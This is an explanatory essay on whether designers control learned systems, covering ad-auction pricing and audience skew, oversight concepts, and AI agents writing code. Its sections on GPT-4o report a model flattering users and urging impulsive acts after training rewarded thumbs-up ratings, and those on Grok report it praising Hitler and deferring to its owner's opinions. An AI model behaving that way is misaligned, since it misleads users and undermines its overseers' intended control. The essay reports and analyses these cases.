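Google offers similar automation. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) studied a US state agency that advertised its website for small businesses on Google Search. The agency hired a marketing company to make its advertising decisions. The company chose the keywords, set an average budget of $65 a day for each of two campaigns, and told Google to maximise clicks in one and conversions in the other. A conversion meant that a visitor to the website clicked a useful link. The company left many decisions, including the bids,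 to Google's software.

Advertisers on Google have also lost some choice over which searches trigger their advertisements. Google matches an advertiser's keywords to other searches it considers related. A federal court found in 2024 that advertisers could no longer opt out of this matching and received less information about what people had searched for, according to an exhibit in the Justice Department's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*. Advertisers who cannot see the searches have difficulty judging the quality of the matches.

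In 2025 both companies set out to automate more. In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta wanted advertisers to be able to automate the whole process by the end of 2026. A business would supply a picture of its product and a budget, and Meta's software would make the advertisement and choose who saw it. A month earlier, Google had announced AI Max, an option that finds searches beyond an advertiser's keywords and rewrites the text of advertisements.

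Advertisers could still make some of these choices themselves in 2026. Meta's *Special Ad Categories* (2026), updated in May, explains how to set an audience by hand and which settings are unavailable for housing, job and financial advertisements. An advertiser that accepts full automation still decides what to sell, how much to spend and when to stop. But automation leaves its media buyers with little to do except judge the results, often from the platform's own reports.

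### How Google raised its prices

The U.S. government's antitrust case against Google produced strong evidence for the designer-control view. In August 2024, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2024) ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Its opinion has a section on "pricing knobs", settings that Google's staff could adjust to change what advertisers paid.

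In the earlier example, B pays $5 because A, the runner-up, has a value of $0.20. If the platform's staff used such a knob to raise the runner-up's value by 10 percent, to $0.22, B would still win with the same bid but would pay $0.22 ÷ 0.04 = $5.50. Google had such a setting, called squashing, which made the runner-up more competitive. Jerry Dischler, who ran Google's advertising products, testified that the company's changes could raise prices by 5 percent for a typical advertiser.

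The court found that Google raised prices through "barely perceptible and rarely announced tweaks to its ad auctions", as quoted in the trade publication AdExchanger. The court thought the only apparent limits on Google's prices were advertisers' complaints and bad publicity. In testimony highlighted by the Justice Department, Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, accepted that a monopolist could influence an auction's result by changing its algorithm.

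This is control by Chin and colleagues' definition, even though Google's staff could not know who would click on what. The same settings would have been much less useful to a small search engine, because its advertisers could have left. The court linked Google's high prices to its exclusive agreements with other companies, so Google's power over advertisers did not come from automation alone.

In its remedies ruling, *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the same court ordered Google to announce material changes to its auctions, so that it could not quietly raise prices by adjusting them. The court did not require Google to give advertisers detailed data about individual searches or to restore exact keyword matching. Google has appealed. If the order works as intended, advertisers will find out about these changes, but Google's staff will still decide which ones to make.

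### How certain Meta had to be about a scam

Meta uses automated systems to estimate how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported from internal documents that Meta banned advertisers only if this estimate was at least 95 percent (article reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). If the estimates are accurate, 900 of every 1,000 advertisers with a score of 90 percent are fraudsters, and Meta let all 1,000 keep advertising.

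Meta charged these suspected fraudsters more, through what it called penalty bids. If the auction counted only half of B's value, B would have to bid more than $10 to beat A, instead of more than $5. Some scammers would lose auctions they used to win, and others would pay Meta more for each victim they reached. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the aim was to reduce scam advertising, and that in tests scam reports fell and advertising revenue fell slightly.

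Executives also limited how much revenue Meta would give up. According to a document from February 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15 percent of its revenue in the first half of that year, or about $135 million. An earlier document put Meta's income from the legally riskiest scam advertisements alone at $3.5 billion every six months. Fortune (2025) reports that when enforcement staff proposed shutting down fraudulent accounts, Meta sought assurance that its growth teams would not object "given the revenue impact".

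Stone said that the documents gave a selective view and that the 0.15 percent figure was from a revenue projection, not a hard limit. Meta had projected that scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue, but Stone called that estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months. It remains unclear from his replies how firmly Meta applied its limits, but they do not suggest that its software chose them.

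Meta's staff were able to reduce banned advertising from China when the company let them. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's revenue from China that came from scams and other banned advertisements from 19 percent to 9 percent. According to a document from late that year, the company asked the team to pause after a change in strategy and "follow-up from Zuck". Meta later disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 percent. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

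People who clicked on a scam advertisement tended to see more of them, because Meta's personalisation system treated the click as a sign of interest. Probably nobody designed the system to find the people most vulnerable to fraud. But once Meta's staff had described the effect in their own documents, they could at least have tried to correct it.

### The same audience on paper, different people in practice

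An advertiser can ask to reach everyone and still reach mostly men, or mostly white people. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) were the first to separate Facebook's effect on who sees an advertisement from the advertiser's. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements. In each comparison, they kept the audience and bidding strategy the same and changed one feature, such as the image or the budget.

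A bodybuilding advertisement reached an audience that was more than 75 percent male on average, and a cosmetics advertisement reached one that was more than 90 percent female. The image had the largest effect on who saw each advertisement. When Ali and colleagues swapped the two images partway through a campaign, the audiences almost completely reversed within an hour, although men and women were clicking at about the same rates as before.

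This suggested that Facebook's software was classifying the images itself rather than relying on who clicked. To check, the researchers made some images 98 percent transparent, so that users saw only a white square and could not respond to the picture. When the ads targeted all American adults, hidden images that were stereotypically masculine still reached an audience about 58 percent male, compared with 44 percent for stereotypically feminine ones.

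Facebook did not report the race of the people who saw an advertisement, so Ali and colleagues used voter records from North Carolina, which include race. They built an audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. They could then use Facebook's reports on where people saw each advertisement to estimate how many viewers were white or Black.

The researchers advertised 11 kinds of job, with five images for each. The audience for lumber industry jobs was 90 percent male and 72 percent white, the audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85 percent female, and the audience for taxi jobs was 75 percent Black. Audiences for the housing advertisements ranged from 51 to more than 72 percent Black. The researchers placed all these advertisements themselves, so the figures do not measure the skew for real employers and landlords.

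The advertiser's budget also affected who saw the advertisement. With the same advertisement and target audience, men made up more than 55 percent of viewers at the smallest budgets and less than 45 percent at the largest. A likely reason is that other advertisers pay more to reach women, so an advertiser with little money loses those auctions. If so, the skew comes partly from competitors' bids, much as the 2010 crash came from the orders of many firms.

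The advertisers in these experiments had clearly lost control of who saw their advertisements, but it is less clear that Facebook had. Facebook had built a system to find people who would click, and the system may have done that even while failing to treat job seekers equally. Corpus and Koenecke cite an argument by Baumann and colleagues that if groups really respond at different rates, even perfect predictions will produce a skew. In that case, more accurate models would not fix the skew, because it comes from the objective of finding people who will click. An engineer might have guessed that advertisements for lumber jobs would be shown mostly to men, but she would have had trouble predicting the effect of an invisible picture.

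Recent evidence from Google shows how much a campaign's objective can matter. Corpus and Koenecke examined 31 weeks of the state agency's two campaigns in 2024, which differed only in whether Google was meant to maximise clicks or conversions. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally. In the campaign for clicks, men made up 55.0 percent of the audience that Google had labelled as male or female, and the skew was consistent. In the campaign for conversions, men made up 48.6 percent overall, and their share moved above and below half from week to week. Men clicked more often in the first campaign, which may explain its skew, but Corpus and Koenecke could not establish the cause from outside Google. They also had to rely on Google's guesses about gender, which were missing for some users.

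Corpus and Koenecke also review earlier audits in which platforms showed advertisements for predatory colleges to Black users more often than to white users, and a Californian campaign for a food benefit reached too few Spanish speakers. The people the campaign missed had no way of knowing that it was supposed to reach them.

### Meta's attempt to correct the skew

Meta has had to try to correct this kind of skew. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued the company, alleging that its system for delivering housing advertisements discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. Meta settled at once. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, it paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time, agreed to build what it called the Variance Reduction System, and dropped a tool for expanding the audiences of housing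 advertisements. Cormican (2022), writing for Meta in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers*, explained that the people who saw a housing advertisement should more closely resemble those eligible to see it.

The system compares two sets of shares. One is each group's share of all the advertising views (impressions) that the eligible audience received on Meta in the past 30 days. The other is the group's share of impressions for the advertisement in question. The variance is half the sum of the differences. If men and women should each receive 50 percent of impressions but receive 40 and 60, the variance is

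½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1,

which means that a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men.

When the variance is too large, Meta uses a second learned model to correct the first. The second model decides whether to raise or lower the bid for each user, and the result feeds into the ordinary auction. Meta does not give this model the user's sex or race, only the latest variance and a set of numbers summarising the user. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system works, the effect is the same as if it had used sex and race directly.

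It did reduce the skew. Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, reported in its first review that 89.7 percent of housing advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions had a variance by sex of no more than 10 percent, against a target of 82.6 percent. For estimated race, the result was 77.2 percent against a target of 72.2 percent. The targets later rose to 91.7 percent for sex and 81.0 percent for estimated race. Meta paid Guidehouse and supplied the figures for the review, so Guidehouse mostly checked Meta's calculations.

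In an independent test, Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of advertisements, with the system switched on for one advertisement in each pair. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it. This comparison somewhat favored Meta, because the researchers had to estimate the correct shares from advertisements the system had already adjusted. But the change in who saw the advertisements does not depend on that estimate. An advertisement for a hair product had an audience that was 60 to 65 percent Black without the system and about 43 or 44 percent Black with it.

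On average, the correction reduced the number of people an advertisement reached by 9.8 percent and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12 percent. In four of six comparisons using the hair product, both groups saw the advertisement less. Advertisers paid the difference because Meta did not cover it.

The settlement's definition of success also left gaps. If 100 men each see an advertisement once and one woman sees it 100 times, men and women have equal impressions, so the advertisement passes. Meta could also meet the targets by correcting small campaigns and neglecting large ones. In a sample of political advertisements, the biggest 19 percent accounted for 79 percent of impressions, and the target for race would have let Meta leave all of these uncorrected. Imana and colleagues did not find that Meta had done this. They found that the system worked much less well for job and credit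 advertisements, to which Meta had voluntarily extended it. When they labelled the hair product advertisement as one of these, its audience was still 55 to 60 percent Black.

Court oversight of the settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. ConductAtlas (2026), an archive of companies' policies, recorded Meta's special rules for housing, job and financial advertisements as still online that September. Those rules limit which audiences advertisers may choose, but they do not require Meta to keep making the bid adjustments that corrected the skew.

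### The five tests in advertising

Advertisers and platforms each control something, but platforms can change the rules under which advertisers make their choices.

| Test | Advertisers | Platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | They choose a budget and a goal from the platform's list | Executives and engineers write the formula, price rule and fraud thresholds |
| Who can foresee the behaviour? | They can expect results like those of past campaigns, but not know who will see an advertisement | Staff can predict many effects on revenue, but not how each advertisement's audience will skew |
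| Who can explain it? | They see only the reports that the platform provides | Engineers can explain the formula, but not every estimate in it |
| Who can correct it? | They can change the advertisement or its audience, often at a higher cost | Staff can change bids or the formula, if executives or a court want them to |
| Who can stop it? | They can stop their own campaigns | The company can block any advertiser, if it will accept the lost revenue |

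The designer-control view fits the right-hand column better than ranking in a feed, because platforms can measure revenue quickly and adjust the auction to change it. Skewed audiences are harder to notice. Facebook could have looked for them before 2019, but a skew did not have to cost it any money, and that year the company still said the government had "no evidence" that its delivery system discriminated. Once the settlement set a target, Meta could reduce the skew without explaining it. This supports the idea that designers can correct effects they cannot foresee, though here someone outside the company had to make them do so.

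Advertisers can try to correct the skew by splitting their budget between groups. Imana and colleagues found that this reached more people than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. Corpus and Koenecke tried it with the state agency in early 2025, using separate campaigns for men and women, and the male share of the audience in the campaign for clicks fell from 55.0 to 52.2 percent. But the narrower targeting made each view more expensive and left out everyone whose gender Google had not guessed. The agency spent almost exactly the same amount on each group, but more men than women still saw the advertisement because women cost more to reach in Google's auctions.

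## Can designers steer a system they cannot predict?

Meta reduced the skew in who saw housing advertisements, although its engineers could not say beforehand whom the system would choose or fully explain the choice afterwards. On a strict version of the lost-control view, they should not have been able to do this. The argument for that version has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Designers cannot foresee what a learned system will do in a particular case.
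2. They cannot explain afterwards why it did so.
3. Nobody can steer a system whose behaviour they can neither foresee nor explain.
4. So designers are not in control of learned systems.

The claim that designers cannot predict or explain what a system does is mostly true of single cases. The claim that they therefore cannot steer it is more doubtful, because most employers cannot predict or explain each thing their employees do either.

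### What designers can foresee

*The responsibility gap* describes an elevator system in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Matthias argues that the manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had adjusted its own parameters while running. He accepts that somebody might prove that overall waiting times will eventually approach the minimum. But he thinks statistics don't help decide who is responsible, because even if 97 percent of elevators perform almost perfectly, the executive may be waiting for one of the others.

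Statistics are more useful than individual predictions for judging who is in control. A building manager can keep average elevator waits short without knowing who will wait longest on Thursday. If she also wants nobody to wait half an hour, she can add a rule, such as one that sends an elevator to any floor where someone has waited five minutes. She may then achieve both goals without being able to predict any particular journey.

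The designer's statistics are reliable only while people use the building much as they did before. Matthias pointed out that when a machine keeps learning in use, its programmer transfers part of her control to its surroundings, including the people in them. Elevator passengers rarely change their plans to suit the elevator, but people who write posts or sell things online change what they write to suit the software.

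### What designers can explain

Matthias called neural networks black boxes and stressed in particular that engineers cannot look up what a network has failed to learn. He added in a footnote that we cannot look into other people's heads either, so we rely on examinations and psychological tests.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, traced some of the calculations inside one of the company's models. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of calculations estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. A chatbot's account of its own reasoning can therefore be wrong even when its answer is right. The tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter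 of the prompts the researchers tried, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of work.

Other researchers look for general tendencies, which may be more useful to a designer than the history of one answer. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues found patterns of internal activity that accompany flattery in two small language models. They could use these patterns to predict, before training, which data would make a model more flattering. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues found a pattern that tracks how far a model has drifted from its usual role as a helpful assistant, and reduced the drift by limiting that pattern. Such methods let designers foresee some kinds of behaviour as well as explain them. But somebody must first think of the trait to look for, and a pattern that predicts flattery in tests may miss a form of it that nobody tested.

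### Employees are unpredictable too

A restaurant owner can run her restaurant without predicting what her waiters will say to each customer or always finding out why one of them was rude. She tells them what she expects, watches some of them work, reads the complaints and dismisses anyone who keeps insulting people. Chin and colleagues make a similar point about a delivery company. It cannot directly control its drivers at every moment, so it sets constraints and incentives, such as a bonus for reaching a delivery target, that make the drivers' own decisions more likely to serve its goals.

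Employers control their businesses without predicting or explaining everything their employees do. Designers can steer a system in similar ways. They choose its objective, check samples of its output, and withdraw a version that behaves badly. Trading firms also limit the positions that neural networks can take when they cannot explain the networks' decisions.

Some of the designers' methods are better than the restaurant owner's. An engineer can run two versions of a model on the same questions, compare the results, and restore an earlier version exactly. The owner cannot run such a comparison on a waiter or return her staff to the habits they had last month.

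In other respects the owner is better off than the designers. Her waiters know many things she never told them, such as that "be friendly" does not mean agreeing with a customer who wants to drive home drunk. They can also tell her that an instruction is stupid. If one waiter misunderstands her, the others probably won't, whereas every copy of a model can make the same mistake at the same time. So the comparison shows that steering doesn't always require foresight or explanation, but it doesn't show that designers steer learned systems well.

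### A flattering chatbot

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had trained the model partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct and another whether users like it. Staff decide how much each signal counts. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

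An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest response 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs give them 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal counts for 80 percent of the reward, the honest response scores

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.76,

and the flattering one scores 0.58. If the primary signal counts for only 40 percent, the honest response scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.74, so training now favours flattery. Nobody has to want a flatterer for this to happen.

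OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests before launch measured it. OpenAI had to choose between these favourable results and the testers' impressions, and it launched the model.

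OpenAI finished releasing the new version on Friday 25 April. By Sunday staff could see something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed "a model that so clearly has different goals than they want for it". OpenAI's published guidelines for the model's behaviour had a section against sycophancy.

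This case can be used to support either view. OpenAI failed to foresee how several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, would combine, but it noticed the result within days, offered a plausible explanation and removed the model. The account is OpenAI's own, and the company called its explanation an early assessment. The flattery was also unusually easy to notice. Willison mentioned in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a post on his software blog, that several journalists had already contacted him about it. If the model had become only slightly more agreeable, OpenAI might have kept it and counted the extra thumbs-ups as progress.

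### When the measure improves and the aim does not

The thumbs-up signal is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote his original version, that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". They distinguish several ways that optimizing too hard for a useful measure can become ineffective or harmful.

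Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that a pattern in data may be real but depend heavily on the institutions in place when people collected it. For example, if a chatbot seldom flatters anyone, a thumbs-up probably goes to a helpful answer. Once training rewards the thumbs-up itself, flattery becomes another way to earn it, and the thumbs-up becomes weaker evidence that the answer helped.

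Employers have this problem too. A driver with a bonus for fast deliveries may leave parcels in the rain. The company can add a penalty for wet parcels once customers complain, and designers can add a test for sycophancy, as OpenAI said it would. These repairs deal with harms that somebody has noticed, but do less for harms that take years to appear or that fall on people who never use the product. In its first statement, which Willison quotes, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

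### A test that could not have shown the loss

Companies often test a change on a small share of users and compare them with everyone else. On a social network, the test can give the wrong answer even when its designers measure exactly what they care about.

A hypothetical social network has 10 million daily users, who spend an average of 30 minutes a day on it. Engineers write a new ranking that favours provocative posts and test it on 1 percent of users for two weeks. Those 100,000 people average 31 minutes a day, so the company releases the ranking to everyone, expecting an extra 10 million minutes a day. A few months later the average is 28 minutes, a loss of 20 million minutes a day.

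The people who write the posts have adapted. Under the old ranking, a calm post by a typical author reached 1,000 people and a provocative one reached 900. When every user has the new ranking, the calm post reaches 800 and the provocative one 2,000. But during the test only 1 percent of the author's possible readers had it, so a provocative post reached

0.99 × 900 + 0.01 × 2,000 = 911 people,

while a calm one reached 998. Authors had no reason to change how they wrote. After the release, a provocative post reached two and a half times as many people as a calm one. Authors wrote more of them, and users who disliked the quarrels visited less.

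| Average minutes per day | Old ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Authors write as before | 30 | 31 |
| Authors have adapted | 27 | 28 |

The test compared 30 with 31, but the release took the network from 30 to 28. The loss came from posts that nobody had written yet when the test ran. Running the test for longer would not have helped much, because 1 percent of readers is too small an audience for writers to tailor their posts to.

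Keeping 1 percent of users on the old ranking after the release, a common safeguard, also fails. Those users would see the same quarrelsome posts as everyone else and spend 27 minutes a day, so the new ranking would still appear to add a minute. If the company restored the old ranking for everyone, the average would at first fall from 28 minutes to 27, and it would recover only if authors went back to writing calmly. An executive who looked at the first week's figures might well cancel the rollback.

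The company could instead test the ranking on a whole country, so that most of an author's readers see it. Engineers would need a similar country for comparison, and any mistake would affect many more people. They might also notice the decline by tracking the network's total over time, although an election or a new competitor could cause the same decline. Facebook faced this problem after 2018, when political parties changed what they wrote to suit its new ranking weights.

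An experiment is therefore good at finding how a change affects its participants while everyone else behaves as before. Some effects also outlast the change that caused them. Users in the X experiment kept following the accounts they had found through the ranked feed, and when OpenAI restored the old model, anyone who had quit a job with ChatGPT's encouragement did not get it back.

### Having enough responses

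Even a designer who notices a problem needs a suitable way to respond. The British psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby expressed this as the law of requisite variety. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica, gives it as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

V(D) is the variety of disturbances that a system faces, V(R) is the variety of responses available to its controller, and K is the variety that the system absorbs without any response, as thick walls absorb some changes in the weather. V(E) is the variety that remains in the outcomes. Variety is measured on a logarithmic scale, so subtracting varieties means dividing numbers of possibilities. If eight disturbances each need a different response, the controller has only two responses, and the system absorbs nothing, there will be at least 8 ÷ 2 = 4 different outcomes. The controller needs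 eight responses to get the same outcome every time.

A small team could still control a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, because the model answers the individual messages, just as a truck driver deals with potholes without telling the delivery company. The designers need enough responses for the situations that the model handles badly. They may lack one, as Meta's automated systems apparently lacked a way to put a warning screen on footage that condemned violence.

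Chin and colleagues distinguish the variety a system has in principle from the variety it will actually use. A heater may be powerful enough for a blizzard but configured never to run at full power. In April 2025 OpenAI was able to withhold an update, but it did not formally treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to do so. It later promised to block launches over such problems even when the metrics were good. A system must also respond quickly enough. A thermostat that measures the temperature once a year cannot keep a room comfortable, however strong the heater is.

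Giving a system more freedom to handle surprises can make it harder to steer. According to Chin and colleagues, more variety in the parts of a system often makes it harder to keep them working towards the goals of the whole. A chatbot that could only recite train times could not flatter anyone into a bad decision, but it would be useless for most of what people ask ChatGPT.

### Grok and the power of a few sentences

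A *system prompt* is written instructions that a company places before every conversation with a chatbot. Staff can rewrite it without retraining the model. In 2025 xAI found that it could change Grok's behavior a lot this way, but not very precisely.

Early on 14 May 2025, an xAI employee changed Grok's prompt, telling it to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then began to write about "white genocide" in South Africa when X users asked about baseball, video games or the new name of a streaming service. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photograph from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got a reply about attacks on white farmers. She told Newsday (2025) that somebody had apparently hard-coded the response and mistakenly made it come up far more often than intended.

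xAI called the change unauthorised. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), it said that somebody had circumvented its code review process. It promised stricter checks and began publishing Grok's prompts. In February it had also blamed an employee for instructions to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. If xAI's accounts are accurate, one person could redirect a chatbot that millions of people might see, much as Wu allegedly redirected Two Sigma's models. This supports the idea that power over learned systems lies with very few people, though not that it lies with the executives.

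The July incident was worse. An update went live late on 7 July, and Grok began to praise Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Staff noticed the problem the next morning, but the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the update had accidentally brought back some old instructions. To find the harmful ones, staff removed parts of the instructions and watched how the replies changed, a method called ablation. They blamed three passages, which told Grok to be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of a user's post, and to reply like a human and be engaging.

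Staff could therefore explain the posts well enough to know which instructions to remove, without tracing the calculations inside the model. But xAI's experiments did not show why asking the model to be engaging could lead it to praise Hitler, so they gave staff little help in predicting how it would respond to new wording.

The company may also have understated its own part. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the holiday weekend just before the incident, xAI added an instruction to Grok's public prompt not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. xAI blamed old instructions that it had restored by accident, but it had added this similar one deliberately. A company can encourage a kind of result without intending the particular one that occurs.

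Removing the old instructions did not give Musk the chatbot he wanted. In a post reproduced by Maginative (2025), he said he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's political replies through the prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He hoped the next model would be better. Meanwhile, Grok 4, which xAI released that month, had a new problem. When users asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI changed the prompt again. In an explanation quoted by Willison (2025), the company said the model had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinions of its own but should align itself with its maker.

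### Meaningful human control

In these incidents, people repeatedly stopped or changed a system whose behavior they had not foreseen. Whether that is enough control depends partly on why control matters. In the debate over weapons that choose their own targets, campaigners and governments have asked for "meaningful human control", usually without defining it exactly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it through two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

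The condition they call *tracking* requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts those reasons depend on. They illustrate it with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. The program did very well, but it had learned to look for snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs were standing in it. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a "wolf". To track the difference, a system has to answer correctly across a wide range of situations, including ones missing from the test. In OpenAI's update, user approval played the same role as the snow, because it usually accompanied a good answer and was easier to learn.

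The other condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person who designed or used the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also understand that others may legitimately blame them for its effects. Because the condition is about capabilities and effects, an engineer could probably meet it through careful testing without being able to explain the model's parameters. It is harder to meet when hundreds of people each understand one component and nobody understands the whole system.

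Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a commander can control a weapon without deciding on every attack, although they doubt that existing military rules will be enough for future weapons. They also apply the idea to civilian systems, such as the collision-avoidance system an airline pilot relies on. Before take-off, the pilot should check that the system will let her do what she ought to do, or have somebody else check, so its designers should make such checks possible. On this account, keeping a system prompt secret from everyone outside the company makes it harder for users to check the system or have it checked.

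Tracking is stricter than Chin and colleagues' idea of control because a company that reliably achieves a goal through a system may still lack meaningful control if the system ignores morally relevant facts. It is also more lenient in one respect, since a system can satisfy both conditions while pursuing bad goals, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept. They also leave open whose reasons count. When Grok followed an employee's political instruction, it acted on someone's reasons, but not the ones xAI said it endorsed. People who disagree about whose reasons count will disagree about whether the system was under meaningful control.

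### Does ignorance excuse the people who deploy?

Matthias argued that holding someone responsible is fair only if that person had enough control, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being free to act differently. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine describes in a manual how it will behave, and an operator who follows the manual takes over responsibility. No manual can do this for a machine that keeps learning. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator knows what it will do, so often neither has enough control to be fairly held responsible. Matthias called this the *responsibility gap*. He observed that when nobody is at fault for an accident, society usually shares the cost through insurance or taxes.

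One reply is that somebody chose to release the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of a drunk driver who causes a crash. He may be unable to control the car by then, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would drive. Few people would excuse him because he could not have known whom he would injure.

The comparison is unfair to careful designers, because driving drunk is always reckless, while releasing a new model can be reasonable. A sober driver who hits a child running out from behind a bus may be blameless, even though she knew all driving carries some risk. A designer's blame depends on whether she could have known about this type of harm, whether she took sensible precautions, and whether she had a safer alternative.

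Matthias anticipated part of this. In another footnote he conceded that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without proper warnings, but added that there might have been no safe alternative to sell. His argument is strongest for one of his own examples, a program that looks for lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. Its designers knew its limits and made it lean towards false alarms, which do harm patients, but less than missed cancers would.

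His argument is much weaker for GPT-4o. OpenAI already had a safer alternative, the previous version, and put it back within days. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy and heard doubts from its own testers. Its staff did not know what the model would say to any particular user, but they could have discovered through testing that it flattered people. The company wrote that launching was "the wrong call". xAI's excuse also got weaker with repetition. By July the company had seen twice that year that a small change to Grok's instructions could alter its public behaviour within hours, so it had good reason to test every change, including accidental ones, before release.

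Ignorance may still excuse designers for a type of harm that nobody had reason to expect. It usually excuses only the first such harm, and only if the designers were looking for harms. A company that does not test for a harm will stay ignorant of it longer than one that does, and it would be odd to hold the careful company more responsible because it knew more. Blaming the people who deploy a system gives them a reason to look for harms earlier, but it does not make the effects of the next prompt easier to predict.

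## Who is in control when AI does the engineering?

When Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction, and when OpenAI restored an older chatbot, executives needed engineers to make the change and check that it worked. AI can now do much of this work. Companies increasingly use *agents*, programs built around a language model that carry out a task in many steps, such as writing code, running it and fixing whatever fails. If engineers have authority because they build a system, they could lose that authority when agents build it instead.

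Suppose a social media company with 100 engineers starts using agents. Its executives might dismiss 90 of them and have the other ten pass executives' instructions to the agents, which would move authority up to the executives. Or all 100 engineers might stay, each directing several agents and reviewing their code, and so keep their authority or even gain some. Or the agents might write more code than anyone can check, in which case engineers and executives would both lose authority, even if they still signed off on everything.

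### What people still approve

In November 2026, Meta gave figures for its use of AI agents to help adapt the models that select advertisements across its products (EconoTimes, *Meta says AI agents cut training costs for some ad models*, 2026). For selected combinations of models and techniques, Meta said, agents cut the median computing needed for training to a quarter, and engineers could handle three times as many adaptations. People still write the auction formula that turns the models' predictions into winners and prices. But an engineer who handles three times as many adaptations in the same hours has a third as much time for each, and neither figure measures how closely anyone examines a new model before Meta uses it to select advertisements.

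In moderation, people still approve the wording of the policy that a language model applies, and the results of testing it.

A trading firm could have AI agents look for signals and backtest them. Under EU rules, someone designated by senior management would still have to approve the finished algorithm, but the approval might mean less. Suppose agents test 10,000 possible signals, of which 100 predict prices, and the backtest passes 80 percent of the real signals and 5 percent of the worthless ones. The approver would receive 80 real signals and 495 worthless ones. A human researcher might test only 20 signals, all of which she has some reason to believe in. If five are real, the same backtest would pass, on average, four real signals and less than one worthless one. The firm can make the agents' backtest stricter, but then whoever decides how strict to make it has more influence over what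 the firm trades than the approver does.

### How much of their own work AI companies automate

The companies that build AI have published the most detailed figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines of code merged into the company's shared production code in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure includes only lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Other software generated some of the remaining lines, so people typed less than 20 percent.

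The typical engineer was also merging eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Lines of code are an even worse measure of who is in control. An engineer who asks for a feature in one sentence and gets 500 lines back may have made every choice she cares about, or may have left a dozen important ones to the agent without noticing.

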